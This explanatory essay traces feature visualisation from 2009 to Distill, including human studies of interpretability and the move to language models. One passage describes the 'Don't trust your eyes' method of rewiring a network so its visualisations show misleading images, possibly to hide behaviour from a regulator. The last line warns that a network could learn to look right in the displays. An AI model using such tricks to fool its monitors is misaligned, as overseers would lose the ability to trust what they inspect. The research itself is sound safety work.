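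Nobody had a full explanation in 2017, but part of the cause is that many layers move their detectors across the image two or more pixels at a time. For example, a detector three pixels wide that moves along a row in steps of two covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. It covers pixels 3 and 5 twice but pixel 4 only once. If every weight is 1, the gradient of its total output is 2 at pixels 3 and 5 and 1 at pixel 4, whatever the image contains. Each adjustment of the image along this gradient therefore deepens a set of stripes, which in two dimensions become a checkerboard.

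### Three ways to suppress the noise

Frequency penalties directly reduce the speckle, where frequency means how quickly brightness varies across the image. A total-variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. But real edges also involve abrupt changes in brightness, so these methods weaken them along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, helps a little.

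With random shifts, the software moves, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step. A speckle pattern that depends on exact alignment with the detectors stops activating the unit when the image moves by a pixel, but an ear can still activate it. Over many steps, the patterns that build up are those that activate the unit at many alignments. The 2017 recipe shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps.

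A learned prior is a model of what real images look like. In one version, a second network trained on photographs turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image, and the software adjusts the list instead of the pixels. This gives the most photorealistic results, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the prior. If the second network tends to draw grass under dogs, grass may appear whether or not the unit responds to it.

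The three researchers also had the software adjust waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, some coarse and some fine, and they scaled these so that the fine ones no longer grew so easily. The images improved and developed faster, though the researchers could not tell whether the change only sped up the optimisation or also led it to different images.

A more recent method, magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), keeps the strength of every wave constant and adjusts only its position. Waves of the right strengths in the wrong positions can still add up to meaningless texture, so *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* overstates MACO's effect when it says the method keeps the result within the range of natural images.

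### From 2009 to DeepDream and Distill

The timeline in *Feature Visualization* credits Dumitru Erhan and colleagues with introducing the core idea in 2009, in a version that used almost no penalty. Most later entries are methods for removing the noise. In 2015, Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the total-variation penalty, Anh Nguyen and colleagues introduced blurring, and Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka introduced random shifts in the Google blog post "Inceptionism". The same year, Jason Yosinski and colleagues released a toolbox that combined a live display of a network's activations with synthetic images made using the group's own penalties.

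DeepDream came from "Inceptionism" and made these images famous outside the field. It maximises the sum of the squared activations in a whole layer, rather than the activation of one unit. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so for the same gradient, a unit with an activation of 5 influences the image five times as much as a unit with an activation of 1. If the software starts from a photograph instead of noise, it exaggerates whatever the layer already detects there, so a cloud that weakly activates some dog detectors gradually turns into a dog.

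By 2017 researchers had both random shifts and the new coordinates. Mordvintsev and Olah, now working with Ludwig Schubert, combined them, published pictures of every channel in GoogLeNet, and released their code as a library called Lucid.

### Synthetic images and dataset examples

Dataset examples are simpler to produce, but the main argument against relying on them is that things in photographs occur together. If every photograph that activates a unit shows a dog on grass, a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to the dog, the grass or both. Activation maximisation should add grass only if grass raises the activation.

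Synthetic images also allow experiments that a fixed collection of images does not. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised an image to activate two neurons at once, one that responded to black-and-white images and one that responded to mosaics, and got a black-and-white mosaic.

Dataset examples can show what activates a unit weakly or moderately as well as strongly, while a synthetic image normally shows a single extreme, which can mislead. For one channel in GoogLeNet, the synthetic image contained eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. Researchers then generated several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had edges curving upwards, so the channel seemed to respond mostly to fur. The dataset examples broadly supported this, and they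 included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

The same technique revealed a neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars. Such a neuron is called polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated things. A single synthetic image of it could easily have left out the cars. But rewarding differences between the images can also introduce features, such as eyes, that have nothing to do with the neuron.

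### Can people use the pictures?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether synthetic images help people predict what a unit will do. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel in GoogLeNet and nine that activated it as little as possible. They also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to choose the one that activated the channel strongly. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with the 2017 method.

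In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. If participants guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. The researchers had intended the photographs as a simple baseline for the synthetic images to beat.

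A second experiment with 23 people found a larger gap, 72% versus 91%. People with experience of these networks did no better than those without. Channels chosen for their clarity gave slightly better results than random ones, but the difference was not significant, even though critics had suspected that published feature visualisations were unusually clear because researchers picked them by hand.

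The comparison arguably favours photographs, because the two images to choose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that interpretability is mainly about how networks behave on natural inputs. This is reasonable, but it limits the result to explaining that behaviour. They also made the task as easy as they could by taking the two photographs from opposite extremes, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than a typical result.

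### Do larger networks have clearer units?

Researchers had some reason to expect larger networks to be easier to interpret, because a network with more units might not have to use one unit for several things. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the same kind of test on 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

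People scored about 80% on each of the nine networks when they had photographs as references, and no network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every network. They were more useful for a network trained to resist adversarial examples than for its standard version, but even there photographs helped much more.

This comparison may be unfair to the newer networks, because researchers had developed activation maximisation mostly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the term that rewards difference for each network, but could not revisit every setting. But the photographs, which don't depend on these settings, didn't show an improvement with scale either.

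The scores fell sharply when the researchers made the task slightly harder. For two of the networks, they took test images from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of using the most extreme photographs. People then did little better than chance with synthetic references, and their accuracy with photographic references also dropped a lot. Evidently, knowing what activates a unit most is little help in recognising inputs that activate it a bit less.

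In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) exposed a flaw in this test with a control experiment. They replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's activation range, which should have been nearly useless. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image as tokens. Participants could rule out the wrong photograph because it resembled the weakly activating references.

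In the 2023 results, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is more than 26 points above its own, which reverses their order. Small differences between networks in the 2023 study are therefore unreliable. The finding that photographs help people more than synthetic images do is better supported, because Borowski and colleagues also ran trials without weakly activating references. With a single strongly activating image, people scored 73% if it was a photograph and about 65% if it was synthetic.

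### Networks altered to produce misleading pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations show almost anything. Their method works because activation maximisation starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph. They trained a small classifier to tell these images from photographs, and it was right 99.49% of the time.

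Suppose a unit F responds to feathers and a unit D responds to doughnuts. The classifier's output E is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. The researchers replaced the feather unit with a new unit A, which they wired up as follows, with k a very large number:

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F, and the unit responds to feathers as before. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The gradient comes entirely from the doughnut unit, so the picture shows a doughnut.

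The researchers did this to every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet, and its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also swap the units' feature visualisations around or make one show the Mona Lisa. In a ResNet-50 they used no classifier. Synthetic images activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so they added units that respond only to these stronger activations. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same feature visualisation, and the network's accuracy did not change. A company could in principle use such tricks to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator who relied on feature visualisations.

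The researchers also tested an unaltered copy of GoogLeNet. They measured how closely the activations that each class's feature visualisation produced in each layer matched those from photographs of that class. A score of 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was roughly zero for the first two-thirds of the layers, so the activations from a synthetic cat image were no more similar to those from cat photographs than the activations from pizza photographs were. The score rose only in the last third.

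Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. They acknowledge that some mismatch between the processing of synthetic and natural images is harmless in the early layers, because a synthetic image can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. The mismatch is harder to dismiss in the middle layers, which are supposed to detect parts of objects. But they checked only the class units in the last layer. Most published feature visualisations are of hidden units, and these might do better because the synthetic image passes through fewer layers to reach them.

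Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method based on finding the most and least activating inputs can guarantee good predictions for the inputs in between. For example, if x is a single pixel between 0 and 1, the functions x¹⁰ and x⁰·¹ both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, so their feature visualisations are identical. At x = 0.5, however, the first gives about 0.001 and the second about 0.93. The proofs cover neural networks in general and even much simpler families of functions, but they do not show that the pictures are uninformative about networks that people actually train. Borowski and colleagues' participants did learn something from the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to form ideas but not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods such as dataset examples.

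### Do the penalties create the picture?

Penalties can make an image misleading even if nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Unpenalised images look like noise, and researchers developed remedies until the results looked good to them. Borowski and colleagues describe feature visualisation as being as much art and engineering as science. They also raise the possibility that networks really are sensitive to patterns people can't perceive, as adversarial examples might suggest. If so, a penalty that removes the noise also removes part of what the unit responds to. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly argues that hand-designed constraints may introduce outside biases, and proposes a replacement called EnergyDPS.

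*Feature Visualization* gives the main reply, that optimisation separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. The blurs and random shifts applied during optimisation carry no information about dogs, so if a dog's ear appears in an image that began as noise, the unit's gradient must have put it there. Anyone can run the image through the network to confirm that it activates the unit. This argument works only without a learned prior, because a prior trained on photographs can supply the ear. The 2017 method did use one fact about real images, the typical correlations between colours in the training set, but these are far too crude to produce an ear.

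The unit's response shows that the pattern in the picture can activate it. The same pattern may not be what activates the unit in photographs, and many other patterns might activate it equally well. The penalty helps determine which of these patterns the picture shows.

If synthetic images isolate the causes of a unit's activation in a way people can use, they should help people predict how changing a photograph changes that activation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested this. People scored 67% with synthetic images and 66% to 67% with the other kinds of reference image, including ordinary and blurred photographs. They did only slightly worse with no reference images.

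### Vision research in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use activation maximisation, but increasingly on units other than single neurons. *SALVE* applies it to the features found by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature, unlike a polysemantic neuron, stands for one thing.

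Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, applied the method to a model of the human brain. They used a photograph classifier's activations to predict the brain responses that a scanner records, then synthesised images to maximise the predicted response at one small spot in the cortex. The images broadly matched what neuroscientists already knew about what different regions respond to, an independent check that is rarely available for units in an artificial network.

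In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue that the field has spent too much effort building and comparing methods. They think the tools are now mature enough for researchers to ask which models people can understand, and whether newer models are any easier to understand. They insist that only measurement can answer these questions, and that researchers should test independent evaluators rather than experts who already know what they expect to see.

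*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, which Colin and Serre also worked on, attempts such a measurement. It compares six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled photographs, and the other four are foundation models, large general-purpose models trained without class labels. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each transformer. For each autoencoder feature they tested, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of where it was active. They then either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, or described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Neither task requires participants to rule out a wrong photograph. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

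| Model | Training | Locating the feature (chance = 50) | Confidence in description |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, and the written descriptions gave a similar result. Colin and colleagues used a heatmap to determine which clicks counted as correct, so some of the uncertainty about attribution methods also applies to the scores. The broad order of the models stayed the same when the researchers used a different attribution method. Because participants saw synthetic images, photographs and heatmaps together, the scores can't show how much the synthetic images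 contributed.

The researchers also report that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs, but six models are too few to establish this. Even a correlation of −0.77, between a model's accuracy at dividing scenes into objects and the quality of people's descriptions, was not statistically significant. The results show more clearly that people did better on models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas of the image. DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2.

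Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which other researchers have held up as an example of an interpretable model. But they were worst at locating those features, and they agreed less on how to describe them than they did for any other model.

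## Why did interpretability take its visual style from computer vision?

Research on image classifiers produced both heatmaps laid over photographs and synthetic images that show what neurons respond to. By the late 2010s these were the best-known pictures in interpretability, although researchers had been visualising the internals of language networks since the 1980s. Four things might explain this: the standing of vision within machine learning, the ease of drawing on a photograph, an argument that pictures describe neurons better than words do, and the later careers of a few researchers.

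### When machine learning mostly meant image classification

In *Mechanistic?*, a history of how the field adopted that word, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) argue that around 2020 "machine learning" still referred mainly to computer vision. Most researchers treated vision results as core machine learning and language as an application. Their evidence is a count from Saphra's 2021 blog post, *Against Monodomainism*, based on Google Scholar searches of papers from ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference.

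| ICML 2020 papers that mention | Vision | Language |
|---|---|---|
| The field's main conferences | 541 (CVPR) | 169 (ACL and its sister conferences) |
| A popular small dataset | 264 (MNIST, handwritten digits) | 16 (WikiText or Penn Treebank) |

Saphra called vision the "unmarked" domain, using a linguistics term for what people assume unless told otherwise. Colleagues who worked on image classifiers said they worked in machine learning, while Saphra said "machine learning and natural language processing".

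The count shows whom ICML authors cited but doesn't explain their choice of visual style, and it may simply reflect a larger literature on vision. But Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, agree that in those years "interpretation" and "explanation" most often meant saliency methods. They give a somewhat different reason: research on single neurons began at about the same time as research on saliency maps, but saliency attracted more interest because most networks were classifiers. If a network's only output is a label, the obvious question is what in the input led to it. The same question arises for a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative, so although the popularity of classification explains why researchers wanted attributions, their usual example was a photograph because of the standing of vision.

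### A gradient in the shape of a photograph

Photographs were also convenient because the gradient of a class score, such as the score for "dog", has the same shape as the photograph, so a viewer can see immediately whether the bright area covers the dog. Even the weights between hidden layers can form a picture. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined two units in GoogLeNet, one that detects small curves and a later one that detects larger curves. The weights connecting them form a 5 by 5 grid, in which the positive weights trace a curve.

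The same gradient is much harder to draw for a sentence. Koupaee and Wang (2018), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP*, show what it looks like. The network represents each word as a vector e, so the saliency of a word for class c,

S(e) = |∂S_c/∂e|

is a whole row of values, one for each component of the vector. Their heatmap has a row for each word and a column for each component, and the columns mean nothing to a reader. To colour the words themselves, someone has to reduce each row to a single number, and the choice of method can decide which word comes out on top. Here is an invented example with vectors of four components:

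| Word | Gradient | Largest value, ignoring sign | Sum, ignoring signs | Sum with signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| plot | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |

Simonyan and colleagues had to make the same choice for photographs, but only over three colours.

Synthetic inputs are harder still for text, because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but a slightly altered word vector usually belongs to no word. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, describe how Nina Poerner and colleagues generated word sequences that strongly activated particular neurons. They replaced the choice of a word with a smooth approximation that gradient ascent could adjust.

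Speech is a good test of how much the shape of the gradient matters. A spectrogram is a picture of sound, with time along one axis and frequency along the other, so vision methods apply to it directly. Andreas Krug and Sebastian Stober tried several of them on a network that turns spectrograms into letters. According to Alishahi and colleagues' summary, attribution maps for individual recordings rarely showed an interpretable pattern. Averaging all the moments that the network had transcribed as the same letter worked somewhat better. Unlike a photograph of a dog, a spectrogram is hard to read even for experts.

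The gradient with respect to the input has the same shape as the input, so it is easy to display as a heatmap, but the heatmap is persuasive only if people can read the input underneath.

### Pictures in place of names

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposes a "semantic dictionary", which labels each neuron with its feature visualisation instead of an index number or a word. It argues that images are the most natural symbols for what an image network learns, because the abstractions it learns are visual. For a network that processes sound, the natural symbols would probably be audio clips.

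Describing neurons in words loses detail. GoogLeNet has several neurons that one might call floppy-ear detectors, but they seem to differ in the droopiness, ear length and surroundings they respond to. Some familiar sights have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network might also learn abstractions that are alien to people, which words could not describe at all.

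The floppy ears are the best part of this argument, because a single label would hide a difference between neurons that the pictures at least suggest. But a viewer still has to work out which details matter. A droopy ear could reflect what the neuron responds to, or it could be a side effect of the penalties used to make the image. Borowski and colleagues found that photographs are more useful than synthetic images, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because their experiment didn't compare pictures with written descriptions.

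Image classifiers also depend on language more than the argument implies. *Against Monodomainism* points out that people choose the classes from the words they have. English has a name for every breed of dog but no common names for different packs of wolves, so a network learns to distinguish the breeds. When a network has learned a distinction that English already makes, a word may describe it with very little loss of meaning.

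Even if the argument is right about vision, the same logic would make pieces of text, rather than images, the natural symbols for a language model's units.

### The methods of text researchers

Researchers who studied language networks had their own methods, some of them visual. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) traces several of these to Jeffrey Elman, who trained networks to predict the next word of artificial sentences. Between 1989 and 1991 he plotted activations over the course of a sentence, clustered words by the activations they produced, and projected the activations onto directions that captured grammatical properties such as singular and plural. The clusters corresponded to categories like noun and verb, although nobody had given the networks those categories.

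Attention maps also came from language research. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues published a translation network with an early form of attention. They plotted its attention weights as shades of grey in a grid, with English words along one side and French words along the other. The grid shows which English words the network used for each French word, including where it reversed the word order of "European Economic Area". It looks like a heatmap, but making it doesn't require a gradient or a photograph.

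The most common method, probing, produced an accuracy score rather than a picture. Researchers run a trained network on sentences that linguists have annotated, record the activations, and train a small classifier to predict a property such as each word's part of speech from them. If the score is high, the activations contain the information, though the network may not use it. Belinkov and Glass cite a probe that could identify tense from a translation network's activations about 90% of the time, while only 79% of the network's translations had the right tense.

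Text researchers ran into the same problem in 2018, the year Adebayo and colleagues found it in saliency maps. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman showed that probes could identify parts of speech quite accurately even in a network with random weights. They suggested that the activations still carried the identity of nearby words, so the probe could learn the grammar by itself.

The first BlackboxNLP workshop, held in 2018 on the analysis of language networks, received 75 submissions, and more than 600 people signed up. Alishahi and colleagues list the dominant themes as changing the input, decoding information from activations, building networks that are easier to explain, and testing networks on simplified or formal languages. Saliency and attention maps were well represented, but they were not among the themes listed. By 2020 the main conference in the field, ACL, had a track for interpretability.

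Saphra and Wiegreffe write that text researchers borrowed saliency methods only occasionally, while Belinkov and Glass write that many visualisation methods for text were adapted from vision. Both can be true, because most research on language networks did not involve visualisation, but text researchers who did use it often borrowed from vision. Some also adapted the title of Zeiler and Fergus's "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks", as in "Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks", "Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP" and "Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation".

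### A name to set circuits apart from saliency

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" while he was still working on image classifiers. It now usually means trying to reverse-engineer the computation inside a network. In two statements from 2024, quoted by Saphra and Wiegreffe, he explained that he wanted to distinguish his work from saliency maps. Many of his colleagues at Google Brain were deeply sceptical of saliency maps, and shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". He hoped that a new name would persuade such people to take a second look. He was recalling this several years later, but his account fits the timing of the critical papers on saliency, including those by Adebayo et al. and Kindermans et al.

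He wanted to set apart the study of circuits, which are small groups of units and the weights that connect them. According to the note on contributions in *Zoom In*, he began trying to understand the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" in 2018. A saliency map concerns one output for one photograph, whereas a circuit is supposed to explain how the network computes something for any input. Researchers can test that explanation by changing the weights and checking whether the result matches their prediction. Olah and colleagues went further with the curve detectors, setting all the weights by hand according to their own account of the algorithm, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals.

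Olah rejected saliency maps but still used other kinds of images. The evidence for the curve detectors also includes feature visualisations, dataset examples, and drawings of curves at different angles. *Zoom In* attributes several of these techniques to neuroscientists who study vision, so part of the style is older than computer vision. The essay compares visualisation to the microscope and to Robert Hooke's drawings, which made people take the microscope seriously. Olah first presented the essay's ideas in a 2019 keynote at VISxAI, a workshop on visualisation.

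The name soon spread beyond circuits. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings:

- research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network
- any research that examines a network's internals
- anything produced by the community that grew up around Olah's work
- all interpretability research, especially on language models

Mechanistic interpretability has also become harder to distinguish from saliency research, because its researchers have gone back to using gradients for attribution. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have tried to restore the distinction by reserving the term "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations that are, among other things, causal and falsifiable.

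### From vision to language

The articles on circuits in image networks ran from March 2020 to April 2021. Several of the researchers then moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, where they worked on language models. Their new series, the Transformer Circuits thread, began in December 2021, according to Wiegreffe (2024). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes Olah as one of the first people to attempt a truly systematic programme for understanding the inside of a network, though he admits that where he has worked influences his view.

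Researchers carrying their habits from vision models to language models may be only part of the explanation, because the two groups overlapped less than that would suggest. *Zoom In* has six authors, and Saphra and Wiegreffe's bibliography lists 27 for *Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 article from the Anthropic group. Only Olah is on both lists. Author lists don't show who designed the figures, and one article is a small sample. But many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability also had no background in vision. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe people from outside language research, and sometimes from outside machine learning, who joined because they feared that language models could threaten human survival.

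These newcomers could still have picked up the style from what they read. Popular guides to the field often began their coverage of language models in 2021 or 2022, which left out most of the earlier research by text specialists. Until mid-2023 the newcomers published mainly on blogs and forums, and many text researchers did not know their community existed. When the two groups met, text researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing probing and ignoring about five years of relevant work. Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, so they are not neutral, but they also credit the newcomers with making the field popular.

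The overall picture is that language-model researchers inherited some of their displays from vision, while others had separate origins:

| Display | Origin |
|---|---|
| Gradient heatmap over the input | Vision, borrowed for text by 2016 |
| Input synthesised to activate a unit | Vision, adapted for text by 2018 |
| Real inputs that activate a unit most | Visual neuroscience, then vision |
| Activations plotted along a sentence | Language networks, by 1991 |
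| Clusters and projections of word activations | Language networks, by 1991 |
| Grid of attention weights | Machine translation, 2014 |

It is harder to say whether circuit diagrams came from computer vision. In 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues had already published a diagram of a network with its weights marked on the connections. *Zoom In* added a feature visualisation for each unit and a small grid of weights for each connection, so that readers could see how the network combined eyes, snout and fur into a dog's head. A text transformer has no synthetic images to put at the nodes, and its weights do not form small images of curves.

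## What did Distill change?

Much of the work on feature visualisation and circuits appeared in Distill, an online machine-learning journal. Its editors wanted researchers to publish explanations and interactive diagrams, and to get academic credit for them.

### A journal for what a PDF cannot hold

Shan Carter and Chris Olah, both of Google Brain, launched Distill on 20 March 2017 with support from OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research. In *Distill* (Carter and Olah, 2017), their announcement on Google's research blog, they complained that machine learning had many journals and conferences but none dedicated to interactive work. Researchers who made an interactive explanation often got no credit unless they also wrote an ordinary paper about it. The journal's overview, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, objects that these "proxy papers" create extra work and divide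 attention.

In *Distill*, a post for the start-up investor Y Combinator, Michael Nielsen (2017) described most academic journals as stuck in the early 1900s. He wanted articles in which readers could change a model, test a hypothesis and immediately see the result. Nielsen sat on the journal's steering committee with Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI and Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind.

Olah and Carter (2017) argued in *Research Debt* that an author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it. An average post on Olah's blog had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 28 hours in total. When everyone in a field reads everyone else, each newcomer adds another explanation for all the others to read, and eventually people cope by specialising. Olah and Carter thought many researchers would like to work on better explanations but had no career path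 for it. Olah admitted on his blog (colah, 2017) that his own explanatory work had often felt illegitimate.

Good explanations took a long time to make. Most of Olah's blog posts had taken him 50 to 200 hours, and according to Distill's guide for authors, an outstanding article often takes 100 hours or more. The volunteer editors spent over 50 hours on some early submissions, helping with diagrams and writing. ML Anthology's index of the journal, *Distill 2017*, lists just five articles for that year.

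Distill's reviewers judged both an article's science and how well it communicated. They posted their comments on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the journal made them public when it published the article. Readers could raise problems after publication, and serious problems that the authors ignored could appear in the article's margin.

The founders also set up a prize for clear explanations published anywhere, with awards of $10,000 from a fund of $125,000. According to its *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy gave $25,000, partly to meet researchers who might be open to thinking about the risks of advanced AI. It estimated a 60% chance that the prize would run equally well without its money.

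### Inside *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues treated feature visualisation, attribution and dimensionality reduction as parts to combine. They argued that machine-learning researchers had developed powerful methods but neglected how to display the results, while interface researchers had built rich displays without engaging deeply with those methods.

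"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" starts with a semantic dictionary, which labels each neuron with a picture. For one position in a photograph, the display lists the neurons from most to least active, so a viewer might see a floppy ear, then a snout, then fur. Repeating this at every position turns the photograph into a grid of small synthetic images. Each cell's area depends on the strength of the activations there, which shows where the layer detected most. Grids for successive layers show edges giving way to shapes and parts of objects.

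The next step was to apply attribution to these hidden layers. Olah and colleagues objected that ordinary saliency maps score individual pixels, which mean little apart from their neighbours and change with the brightness of the photograph, and that each map covers only one class. They calculated how much each position in a hidden layer contributed to each of the 1,000 classes, then used dimensionality reduction to fit the results into a single map. When the viewer points at a position, the display lists the classes that position most supports and shows which positions in other hidden layers are connected with it. They said that designing the interface led them to this layer-to-layer attribution.

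The figure at the top of the article applies the same idea to channels. It helps a viewer work out why GoogLeNet preferred one label for a photograph, such as "Labrador retriever", to another. It takes the channels of a middle layer called mixed4d, shows each as a feature visualisation, and uses attribution to pick out those that matter for the two labels. With invented numbers, and attribution again calculated as activation times gradient, three channels might look like this:

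| Channel | Activation | Gradient, "Labrador" | Gradient, "tabby cat" | Attribution, "Labrador" | Attribution, "tabby cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Floppy ear | 5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Pointed ear | 2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

The fur channel is the most active, but it supports both labels equally, so it can't explain the choice. The floppy-ear channel puts "Labrador" ahead by 3.0, and the pointed-ear channel reduces the lead by 1.6.

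Pointing at the floppy-ear channel brings up a heatmap of where it was active. If the heatmap covers a curtain, the viewer knows something has gone wrong. But the heatmap shows activation rather than attribution, so if the channel was active on both the dog's ears and the curtain, the viewer can't tell which raised the score for "Labrador".

### Fewer things to look at

Hundreds of channels are too many for a viewer to inspect, and Olah and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce them to a few groups. Here is an invented layer with three positions and three channels:

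| Position | Floppy ear | Fur | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Cheek | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawn | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Two groups are enough to reproduce these nine activations, although a real layer does not divide this neatly. One group combines floppy ear and fur in the ratio 2:1, and is twice as strong at the ear as at the cheek. The other is grass, which appears only on the lawn. Each group gets its own feature visualisation and a heatmap of its strength at each position, so the viewer sees both what the layer detected and where.

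"Non-negative" means no group can contain negative amounts, so one group can't cancel out another. This makes the summary less compact, but Olah and colleagues found the groups seemed more independent and more meaningful.

The purpose of the display determines which numbers to factorise. Groups made from activations summarise what the network detected, those made from gradients show what would change its output, and those made from attributions show what produced its output. To trace a concept through several layers, the groups in one layer should combine to form the groups in the next. Olah and colleagues proposed a way to do this but were not confident it was the best one.

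They then described all their displays with a simple grammar. Every element of a display has a content, such as activations or attribution, and a style of presentation, such as feature visualisations or an ordinary chart. It also has a substrate, meaning the layer it describes and how the designer divides that layer into neurons, positions, channels or groups. Operations such as filtering connect the elements. A semantic dictionary, for example, presents the activations of a layer's neurons as feature visualisations.

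Designers can also use the grammar to come up with displays that nobody has built. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had a method for finding the training examples that most influenced an output. With training examples as another substrate, a display could show which photographs did most to make the floppy-ear detectors fire, or to make them support "Labrador retriever". The grammar doesn't show whether people would understand the result. Olah and colleagues called their interfaces speculative and reported no tests with users.

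### The doubts and the division of labour

Olah and colleagues were unsure whether viewers could trust these interfaces. They did not know whether a neuron keeps the same meaning across different photographs, or whether its feature visualisation shows that meaning accurately. They had already found polysemantic neurons, and suggested showing several varied images for each. They also argued that a detector can be useful without being flawless.

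The other doubt concerned attribution. If the output depends on two inputs jointly, the credit each one gets can depend on the path taken from the baseline, as with the function that returns the smaller of its two inputs. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" argues that the relationship between neighbouring layers is close to a weighted sum, so the problem hardly arises there. This is a good reason to trust attribution from one layer to the next. For layers further apart, the paper reports only that, in the team's experience, attribution between high-level features and the output was much more consistent than attribution to pixels. The Labrador interface depends on this weaker evidence, because several layers separate mixed4d from the output.

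They also warned that if people one day used these displays to train a network to give the right answer for the right reasons, the network could learn to look right in the display without changing how it reached its answers.

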